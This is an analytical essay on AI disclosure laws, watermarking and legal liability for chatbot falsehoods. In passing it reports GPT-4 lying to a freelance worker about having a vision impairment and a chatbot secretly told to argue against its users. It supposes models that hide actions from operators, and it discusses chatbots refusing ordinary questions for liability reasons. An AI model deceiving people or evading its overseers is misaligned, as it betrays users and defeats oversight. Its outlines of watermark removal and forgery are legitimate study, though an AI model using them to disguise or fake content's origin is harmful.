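Disclosure duties require that people be told AI is involved, but do not require the AI's statements to be accurate. They therefore avoid the hardest problem with truthfulness standards, which is that someone has to rule on whether a statement is true. However, a chatbot that recommends 8 grams of paracetamol, a dangerous dose, can still comply if the user knows the advice comes from a chatbot.

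Lawmakers have created three duties. A chatbot may have to tell the person it is talking to that it is AI. Whoever publishes a synthetic picture, recording or article may have to put a visible label on it. The company whose system made the content may have to add a mark that software can read, even if people can't see it. All three duties could apply if an advertiser's AI agent phones customers in a celebrity's cloned voice.

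Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains each of these duties. According to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left most of Article 50 on schedule.

| Duty under Article 50 | Who owes it | Applies from | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot identifies itself | The provider, meaning the company that offers the system under its own name | 2 August 2026 | Cases where the AI is obvious; authorised police work |
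| Visible label on deepfakes and on some published text | The organisation that uses the system professionally | 2 August 2026 | Private use; text with human review and an editor responsible for it; authorised police work |
| Machine-readable mark | The provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | Routine editing; source code; very short outputs; authorised police work |

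### Chatbots that must identify themselves

California passed an early bot law in 2018, which took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, but only if the person using the bot intends to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. The law places no duty on the platform that hosts the bot.

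That law has the same weakness as other rules based on intent. It also applies only when someone is selling something or seeking a vote, and nobody was doing either when GPT-4 told a freelance worker that it had a vision impairment.

Newer state laws drop the intent requirement and focus on companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the operator knows that the user is a minor, it must also repeat the notice at least every three hours during a conversation. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve such laws in September 2026. New York's, California's and Hawaii's were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

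All twelve states require providers to disclose clearly that the user is talking to an AI, but they differ on how often providers must do so and which chatbots are covered. Most cover only systems with human-like features that maintain a relationship over several conversations, while Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation. Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots for business purposes or for narrow functions such as a video game feature. Washington goes furthest in restricting claims to be human, requiring providers to stop a chatbot from expressly making that claim to any user. Several other states forbid it only when the user is a minor. These restrictions matter because a chatbot can display a notice at the top of the screen and still claim an hour later to be a person.

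Companies have helped to shape these exemptions. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho, and found them strikingly similar to a law that Oregon had just passed. All but Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots built into another service, which could have excused popular products from Google and Meta. Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered questions about who had written the exemptions. An official of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The similar wording suggests coordination but doesn't show who drafted it. The final law differs from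 the bill in at least Hawaii, where the exemptions seem to have been removed.

Article 50 is broader than any of the state laws because it covers every AI system meant to interact directly with people, whatever its purpose. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as adequate notice. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or saying that "this system uses LLMs". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The provider will probably need to add reminders if the chatbot acts as a companion, gives health or financial advice, or talks to children. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever somebody asks.

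The exemption for obvious cases raised questions while the rule was still a draft. In *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations*, El Ali, Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues (2024) asked 16 researchers, designers and engineers what the draft left unclear. They collected 149 questions, including who decides when the context is obvious enough. Under the guidelines, the provider decides and has to defend the decision. The exemption applies only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. It covers a coding assistant sold only to professional programmers, but not a help-desk chatbot on a public website.

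Disclosure is harder to ensure with agents, because a provider cannot always predict whom they will contact. The Commission wants providers to design agents to disclose that they are AI, and whom they act for, wherever they are reasonably likely to encounter a human. GPT-4's message to the freelance worker would fail both requirements. A customer service worker who drafts replies with AI and properly checks them before sending does not have to tell the customer, because the customer is dealing with a person.

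### Visible labels on synthetic content

The EU requires organisations that use AI professionally, such as a broadcaster or an advertising agency, to label deepfakes. The Commission interprets the term broadly. A video can count even if the person in it doesn't exist, as long as they plausibly could, and even if nobody meant to deceive. A video of an elephant driving a car needs no label because nobody would believe it. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the creator can place the disclosure where it does not spoil the work.

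AI-generated text needs a label only if somebody publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The publisher can still omit the label if a competent person has properly reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that meets both conditions can therefore run an article that AI largely wrote without telling its readers. This exemption is defensible if the label is meant to warn people about unchecked machine output, but less so if readers have an interest in knowing whether a person or AI wrote the article.

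A larger gap is that the Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. The Commission's examples include individuals who spread deepfakes on social media. The platform isn't responsible either, because it did not use the AI system, and the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve labels and marks. If a man posts a deepfake of his local mayor out of a personal grudge, Article 50 may not require anyone to label it, although defamation law may still apply.

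China closes much of this gap by giving platforms a duty of their own. Its labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, with a mandatory technical standard. Companies that generate content must add labels that people can see or hear in cases likely to confuse the public, such as imitated voices and generated faces. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the content. Platforms then have to check what users upload:

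- If the metadata contains a hidden label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- If there is no hidden label but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform says that it may be.
- If the platform only finds other traces of AI generation, it marks the content as suspected.

A company may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the company must keep records for at least six months. The measures also forbid people from maliciously removing, forging or hiding labels.

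The Chinese system covers more content, but it carries a risk to privacy. The hidden label includes the name or code of the service and a reference number for the content, which could help the authorities trace a file to an account. Under the European guidelines, by contrast, providers should not process information about the content's creator for marking or detection.

### Machine-readable marks and how they are lost

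Because a visible label depends on somebody choosing to add it, Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video when their systems generate them, and to make sure that people can detect the mark. Spelling corrections and translations need no mark, but AI summaries do. Open-source systems have no general exemption, although the duty does not apply to developers that release only a model rather than a complete system.

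A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, under the code no single technique is enough to meet the Act's requirements, so providers generally have to use at least two, such as signed metadata and a watermark. They must also offer a way to check content, in principle for free. By February 2027, different companies' watermark detectors must work together, so that a journalist does not have to try each one in turn. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek or the image company Midjourney. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that their methods are adequate.

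In C2PA, the main industry standard for signed metadata, software records how it made a file and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. The company behind the software signs both with a secret cryptographic key. A viewer's software then recomputes the hash and checks the signature against the company's public certificate. If both match, the record came from that company and nobody has changed the file since.

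The seal is hard to forge but very easy to remove. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many websites and messaging apps strip metadata from uploaded pictures. People therefore cannot tell from a missing record whether an image is real. A valid signature also proves only who signed the record, and somebody could use a trustworthy camera to photograph a fake on a screen.

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it survives a screenshot. For images, a program makes slight changes to the pixels that people cannot see but a matching detector can. Text has no pixels to adjust, so the watermark has to lie in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described an influential method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*:

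1. Before the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), the program uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list.
2. It makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The model can still pick a red one when only that word will do.
3. A detector with the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens.

If half the vocabulary is green for each token, 200 tokens of human writing will contain about 100 green ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that average and would occur by chance in about one in a hundred million texts. But in a text of 20 tokens, the same proportion is 14 green tokens, and at least that many would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

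The code exempts text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) from watermarking, and plain text cannot carry metadata, so a fraudulent text message or short social media post may have no mark at all. Watermarks also work poorly when the model has little choice of words, as in a list of capital cities.

Rewriting a text weakens its watermark. If a paraphrase destroys the pattern in half of the 200 tokens, the expected green count falls from 140 to 120. About one in 350 human-written texts reaches that count, so a detector that flagged it would wrongly accuse many people on a site with millions of posts. Image watermarks have a similar weakness. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues removed watermarks by adding noise to the images and having a generative model reconstruct them. The resulting pictures looked much the same as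 the originals.

Forging a watermark may be worse than removing one, because it lets someone discredit a genuine text. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) inferred the rules behind several text watermarks by sending the model many queries. For less than $50, they could then remove a watermark or add it to text the model had not written, with an average success rate above 80%. Someone who downloads a model can also often switch off a watermark added by separate software.

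Marks will therefore catch careless people more often than determined ones. They are still useful, because much misleading content is spread by people who never try to hide its origin. Coverage is also improving. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, reports that Google is partnering with Apple, NVIDIA, OpenAI and others on its SynthID watermark. But these measures do little for victims of voice-cloning fraud. Brookman (2025), in *Statement of Justin Brookman*, told a US Senate subcommittee about a British energy executive who wired $240,000 to Hungary because he thought he was speaking to his boss. A watermark in the audio would have helped him only if it had survived the phone line and his phone had checked for it.

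### Effects on purchases, trust and persuasion

Companies have a strong reason to hide that customers are talking to a bot, according to a field experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) in *Machines vs. Humans*. A Chinese financial services company randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a scripted sales call from a human or a voice chatbot. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers became curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

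The loss of sales was smaller when the chatbot revealed itself later in the call, which helps to explain why the EU requires notice by the first interaction at the latest. It was also smaller among customers with more experience of AI. Far more people use AI now, so the 2019 figure is probably too high an estimate of what disclosure would cost a company today. Whether the lost sales were a harm is debatable. The bot was as good at the job as a skilled worker, so some customers may have turned down a useful product out of prejudice, but they were entitled to decide whom they dealt with.

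Labels seem to have much less effect on whether an argument persuades people. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on attitudes, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

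Labels on news headlines gave a different result. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less willing to share it. The effect was a third as large as the effect of labeling a headline false. But it was just as strong for true headlines as for false ones, and it also applied to headlines written by humans. Many participants assumed the label meant AI had written the whole article without human help.

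These results are easier to reconcile if disclosure mainly affects whether people want to engage. The customers in China could end the call, whereas Gallegos and colleagues' participants read the whole message whatever its label. A headline gives readers few reasons to believe it, so they rely more on its source. If this is right, disclosure protects people who would rather not deal with a machine but does little for those who keep listening. Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's persuasive advantage to the number of claims it makes, which a notice at the start of the conversation would not reduce.

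### Ignored labels and unlabelled fakes

Participants in an experiment usually notice a label because the researchers put it in front of them. On real websites, people learn to overlook notices that appear everywhere, as many do with cookie banners. The Commission's guidelines mention this "banner blindness" and advise providers to fit the notice to the context. More frequent reminders may not solve the problem, because people learn to ignore notices they see repeatedly.

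A label that people notice can make unlabelled fakes look more credible. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this *The Implied Truth Effect*. In one of their experiments, with 1,568 participants, people who saw no warnings would have considered sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When the researchers marked some of the false headlines as false, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for the unmarked ones, apparently because readers assumed that somebody had checked the unmarked headlines.

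Those warnings concerned truth, not AI, so the effect of AI labels could be smaller. It could still occur, because honest publishers will label their synthetic content while fraudsters leave theirs unlabelled. When Pennycook and colleagues also marked verified headlines as true, people no longer took a missing label as a sign of accuracy. Signed metadata could do something similar for photographs if cameras and news agencies used it to show where genuine pictures came from, though many genuine pictures would still have no signature.

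The most basic limit of a label is that it reveals only that AI made the content, and does not correct anything false in it. El Ali and colleagues cite a study in which people linked the phrase "AI generated" with AI content whether or not the content was misleading. An accurate AI-generated diagram and a fake photograph of a riot would get the same label. A chatbot's notice also does not reveal what its owner wants. Participants in the covert persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues knew that they were using a chatbot, but not that it had instructions to argue against their views.

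Disclosure therefore works best when people are mistaken about whether they are dealing with AI. A lonely user who believes that a companion is human, or a voter who takes a thousand bots for a thousand citizens, is wrong about the fact being disclosed. Disclosure helps less when someone asks about paracetamol, because they need the right dose, which the notice doesn't give.

### The compelled-speech objection

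In the United States, the First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. Courts are normally suspicious of compelled speech but more lenient about factual notices in commerce. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. Under that ruling, a state may compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

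"This is an AI system" seems to fit that test well, because it is short, factual and about the company's own product. But the Court has arguably narrowed the rule since. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to apply *Zauderer* to a notice that told patients at certain pregnancy clinics about state-funded services, including abortion, because the notice did not concern the clinics' own services and the subject was controversial. The Court also rejected a notice for unlicensed clinics, partly because California had shown only a hypothetical harm. A state defending a chatbot notice should therefore present evidence that people mistake chatbots for humans, which is easier for companion apps than for a tool that everybody knows is AI.

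The objection is much stronger outside commerce. California's 2018 law covers bots that try to influence votes, and political speech has the highest protection. Even here, *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) gives some support for a simple notice. The Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers state what share of donations they passed on to charity, but added that a state could make them disclose that they were professionals. Saying "I am a bot" is closer to the second requirement. A compulsory label on a parody video is harder to defend because it changes the work itself, and the labelling rule in California's election deepfake law faced this problem.

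Enforcement could also threaten the anonymity of human speakers. In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), Lamo and Calo point out that an anonymous person accused of being a bot might have to reveal their identity to prove otherwise. The US Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets since 1995. Placing the duty on the company that runs a chatbot avoids most of this danger, because the company already knows that its product is a machine. But a rule that reached political botnets would have to cover every account holder, which would put anonymous speakers at risk.

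## Liability for harm caused by AI falsehoods

Someone who takes 8 grams of paracetamol on a chatbot's advice may end up in hospital, even if the chatbot said at the start that it was AI. To recover the cost, they would have to sue under tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause others.

Liability compensates the injured person, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to prevent harm. The company, which usually knows the system best, decides which precautions are worth taking, so officials don't have to foresee how a chatbot will go wrong. But each claimant has to discover the falsehood, find a lawyer and prove a case.

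| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Why AI falsehoods fit badly |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, which caused harm | There are few settled practices to judge a developer against, and courts seldom compensate purely financial loss |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The defendant owed a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement; the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost by it | A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes may make reliance unreasonable |
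| Defamation | A false and damaging statement about the claimant reached someone else, and the publisher was at fault | No human chose the words, and few people may have seen them |
| Strict product liability | A defective product caused the injury, whether or not anyone was careless | Courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products |

### Advice from a company's own chatbot

Claimants have a good chance of winning when a company's chatbot misinforms customers about the company's own services. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that they could not claim it after travelling. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied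 for the reduced fare within a week of the first booking. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers had no reason to trust one page over another. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt interest, fees and C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement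 fares.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, but Rivers still found the airline careless. If Moffatt had needed an expert to explain what a careful airline would have done, the claim would not have been worth bringing. The decision does not bind courts and, as Business Law Today notes, did not come from one. But its central point, that a company cannot disclaim responsibility for its chatbot, is hard to dispute.

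The paracetamol user would have a harder case against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling Moffatt a service. A developer whose chatbot answers questions on every subject for free has a weaker relationship with each user, and it usually tells them to check the answers. But the paracetamol user has suffered a physical injury, which courts compensate more readily than lost money.

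### False claims about real people

Defamation law protects the person a falsehood is about, who may never have used the AI. Section 230, which protects platforms that host other people's posts, probably does not protect AI companies, because their own systems produce the words. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not protect AI-generated content. Public figures must still prove actual malice, meaning a knowing or reckless falsehood, while private individuals generally need to prove only negligence.

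*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how such a claim can fail. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the group. The journalist was suspicious and realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, the ABA Journal reported.

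*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, sets out the judge's reasons. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned him about errors. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut an expert who described OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. He also admitted that he had lost nothing. The judge rejected his argument that releasing a model known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, because it would make developers liable for every error however careful they were, which would be strict liability.

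According to Goldman's blog, the suit is too weak to settle much but has two worrying implications. If disclaimers defeat defamation claims, people defamed by AI have no remedy. And if courts measure care by industry practice, a company as large as OpenAI will nearly always meet the standard, because it largely sets that practice.

Later claimants have tried to avoid Walters' problems by showing that the company knew about the falsehoods. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements that its AI systems made between August and October 2025, including that he had sexually assaulted several women and shot a man. He had written to Google's legal department twice before any of these statements appeared. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google*, 2026). She distinguished *Walters*, which the Georgia court had decided after both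 sides gathered evidence. She had not yet seen Google's disclaimers, and his letters might show that Google knew about the problem and did nothing.

Adams's ruling is a weak guide to who will win, because a Delaware claim survives at this stage if success is merely possible. Google also assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory. To show that other people had seen the falsehoods, Starbuck relied partly on a statement generated by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was trusting a system he accused of constant fabrication. Adams accepted the figure for now because the system might conceivably keep such a count, though it seems more likely that the number was made up.

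Starbuck had also sued Meta in April 2025, after its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. They settled that August before any court ruled on the claim, and he agreed to advise Meta on political bias in AI.

In *Keene v. Google*, James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google for defamation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He says that Google apologised privately but that false statements continued until September 2026. Mealey's reported in January 2026 that Google argued its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not take the summaries as fact. In September 2026 the judge let part of the case proceed, finding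 that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Keene filed an amended complaint in October, and his allegations remain unproven.

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, may have the strongest American case. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews contained the false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes one customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract because of the search results, even after Wolf River's chief executive told the customer they were false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. It does not appear to be a public figure, so it should not have to prove actual malice, and unlike Walters it can point to lost sales. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state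 court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. PPC Land counted at least six AI defamation suits in the United States in two years, including this one.

In May 2026 a German court, the Munich Regional Court, went further and issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating false claims about two publishers. Searches for the companies' names with the word "scam" had produced an AI summary wrongly linking them to scams, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university. PPC Land reports that the court held Google directly responsible and did not accept that users can be expected to check such answers themselves. According to Security Management, the court also found that AI-generated statements have no free-speech protection. Google said it would appeal. An injunction stops a known falsehood more quickly than an award of damages, but it does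 not compensate companies for customers they lost before the order.

Many of these claims depend on the company having ignored a warning. This gives companies a good reason to correct reported errors, but much less reason to prevent the first one. Relying on warnings also works better for defamation than for other falsehoods, because people often search for their own names, whereas they cannot warn a developer about a wrong dose before they receive it.

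### Chatbots as defective products

Strict product liability would spare claimants from proving carelessness, but they would first have to show that a false answer is a product defect. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas and information in a book are not a product. It distinguished navigation charts for pilots, which other courts had treated as products because they work as technical tools. A chatbot that calculates a dose somewhat resembles both, since it provides information as a book does and can be used as a technical tool like a chart.

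The most important American ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway had to assume that her factual claims were true, because the case had not reached trial.

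Conway treated the app as a product where the alleged harm came from its design, but not where it came from ideas or expressions in the conversations. The alleged design defects included programming characters to imitate human mannerisms, such as appearing to type, and failing to check users' ages. She also allowed a negligence claim, on the basis that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control.

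One of the surviving claims was about deception. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people, and that her son believed it. Conway let this claim proceed under Florida's consumer protection law, which requires a private claimant to show that the deception harmed someone. The FTC needs to show only that a practice is likely to mislead. Other characters presented themselves as therapists, but Conway noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that her son believed they were licensed.

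AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) objected to Conway's refusal to treat chatbot output as protected speech at that stage. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raised the possibility that such suits could overwhelm and destroy the AI industry, or that early victories would give claimants false hope. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this and several similar suits, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability, Fortune (2026) reported. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or seek to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). If the settlement holds, no higher court will rule on the matter in this case.

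The line between design and content is easy to apply to a missing age check but hard to apply to a false answer. The paracetamol user could argue that the chatbot was defective because it lacked an automatic check on doses. The company would reply that the harm came from a sentence about medicine, which is information. Both descriptions are accurate, because a chatbot's design produces every sentence it writes.

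### Bills and directives that would change the rules

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out the defence that Air Canada seemed to be making. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It may still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether somebody else was partly to blame, so the claimant has just as much to prove as before.

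US Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue when a developer's lack of reasonable care causes harm. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* notes that "harm" would include emotional distress and highly offensive distortion of a person's behaviour, which could cover manipulation that causes no physical injury. The magazine objected that the bill would divert developers' money into making their tools excessively safe, and doubted that it would pass as written.

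New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would be much stricter. Lauren Giella, in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (2026), reports that the bill would require companies to ensure their chatbots injure no users, and that companies could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill covers general-purpose and customer service chatbots as well as companions, and applies to distributors as well as developers. In October 2026, a committee approved it by five votes to one, with one abstention, and it then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

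Under A5607, the paracetamol user would not need to show that a better check was available, but would still have to prove that they took the dose because of the chatbot and that the dose damaged their liver. The duty protects users, so the bill would do less for a company like Wolf River, which lost business because of what other people read.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A company can defend itself by proving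 that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but this would be hard to argue when a chatbot invents facts, because chatbots are well known to do so.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation, so neither Moffatt nor Walters could have used it. Its preamble states that information is not a product. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), a newspaper health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who did so suffered a toxic reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An answer that software composes for one user is easier to call a malfunction than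 a printed column is, but courts have not yet decided whether that difference matters.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who had to prove fault under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for financial loss and defamation therefore still depend on the laws of each member state.

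### How large damages must be to deter

Even a liability rule that favors plaintiffs will not deter companies if most injured people never sue. Some never discover that an answer was false, and others lost less than a lawsuit would cost. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) sets out a standard solution, which is to increase the award in the cases that succeed.

Suppose each falsehood causes harm *h*, and a share *q* of these harms leads to a judgment with damages *D*. For each harm, the company expects to pay *q* × *D*. To make it bear the full cost of what it causes, that amount has to equal *h*:

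*q* × *D* = *h*, so *D* = *h* / *q*

If a chatbot causes 1,000 harms of $10,000 each, and 5% of them lead to a judgment, there will be 50 successful claimants. When they recover only their losses, the company pays $500,000 for $10 million of harm. It would not spend $2 million on a fix that would prevent all of that harm. Multiplying damages by 1/0.05, or 20, gives each successful claimant $200,000. The company then pays the full $10 million, so the fix becomes worthwhile.

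The extra $190,000 would apply even to an honest mistake, since it is not a punishment for bad behaviour. This makes it hard to fit into American law, where punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and here the ratio is 19 to 1.

Courts also have to estimate *q*, which is difficult because nobody counts the people who never sued. If the true share is 20% and the court assumes 5%, the company pays four times the harm it caused. A company that hides its chatbot's errors lowers *q*, so evidence of concealment would justify a larger multiplier. Group lawsuits can bring many small claims to judgment together, which raises *q* and reduces the need for a multiplier.

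### Harms larger than the company

The multiplier stops working when the damages exceed what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deceiving its operators and causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million. But the company cannot lose more than $10 billion, so even if it is certain to be sued, its expected payment is only $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend $20 million to eliminate the risk, even though doing so would prevent $100 million in expected harm. Raising damages to $200 billion would not change this incentive, because the company would already be bankrupt.

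With a low *q*, the problem begins at much smaller harms. At 5%, a harm of $500 million already requires damages of $10 billion, which is everything the company has. A disaster would probably lead to lawsuits more often than a wrong answer about a fare, so *q* should be higher for disasters. But a catastrophe could also destroy the evidence or leave no functioning court to hear the case.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller harms from failures that could easily have been much worse. For example, a model might hide its actions from its operators and destroy $50,000 of a customer's data before engineers stopped it. A court would ordinarily award $50,000. Under Weil's proposal, it would add punitive damages that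 reflect the catastrophic risk the developer took by releasing the model, even if the developer had not acted maliciously or recklessly.

In the example of the $10 billion company, ordinary liability lets the company ignore $90 million of expected harm. If a release this risky led on average to 30 successful near-miss claims, adding $3 million to each would make up the shortfall. The company could afford these payments and would make them before any catastrophe happened. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance and make them strictly liable for some harms from advanced AI, arguing that building such systems is abnormally dangerous.

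The proposal depends on judges having warning signs to act on. A catastrophe might come without a near miss, and a model that deceives its developers well might leave no evidence of one. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about that chance. $3 million on top of $50,000 is a ratio of 60 to 1, well above the Supreme Court's usual limit, although the Court did allow for potential as well as actual harm in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), which gives Weil's approach some support. The incentive his proposal creates is still better than none, since a rough estimate of the risk will usually be closer to the truth than zero.

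### Causation, caution and insurance

Lawsuits over AI falsehoods often face doubts about whether the falsehood caused the harm. A person who acts on bad advice may have found the same advice elsewhere, and a suicide rarely has a single cause. Sewell Setzer's therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, had attributed his difficulties to social media. But chat records can show what the AI said and how the user replied, often minute by minute, which is more evidence than most claimants have after talking to a human adviser. Presumptions like those in the EU directive can help with technical questions about the system. Neither chat records nor presumptions help with damage spread across society, such as more polarised opinions, because no individual can show what they lost.

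Another worry is that liability will lead companies to make their models too cautious. Suppose a free chatbot answers a million questions about medicines. The answers are worth $1 each to users, but ten of them are wrong and cause $10,000 of harm each. Users gain $1 million and lose $100,000. If the company earns 5 cents per answer, its revenue is $50,000. Under strict liability it would do better to refuse every question, because it would be liable for the harm but not for the help it withheld. Similarly, in late 2024 ChatGPT ended conversations rather than write the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been to prison.

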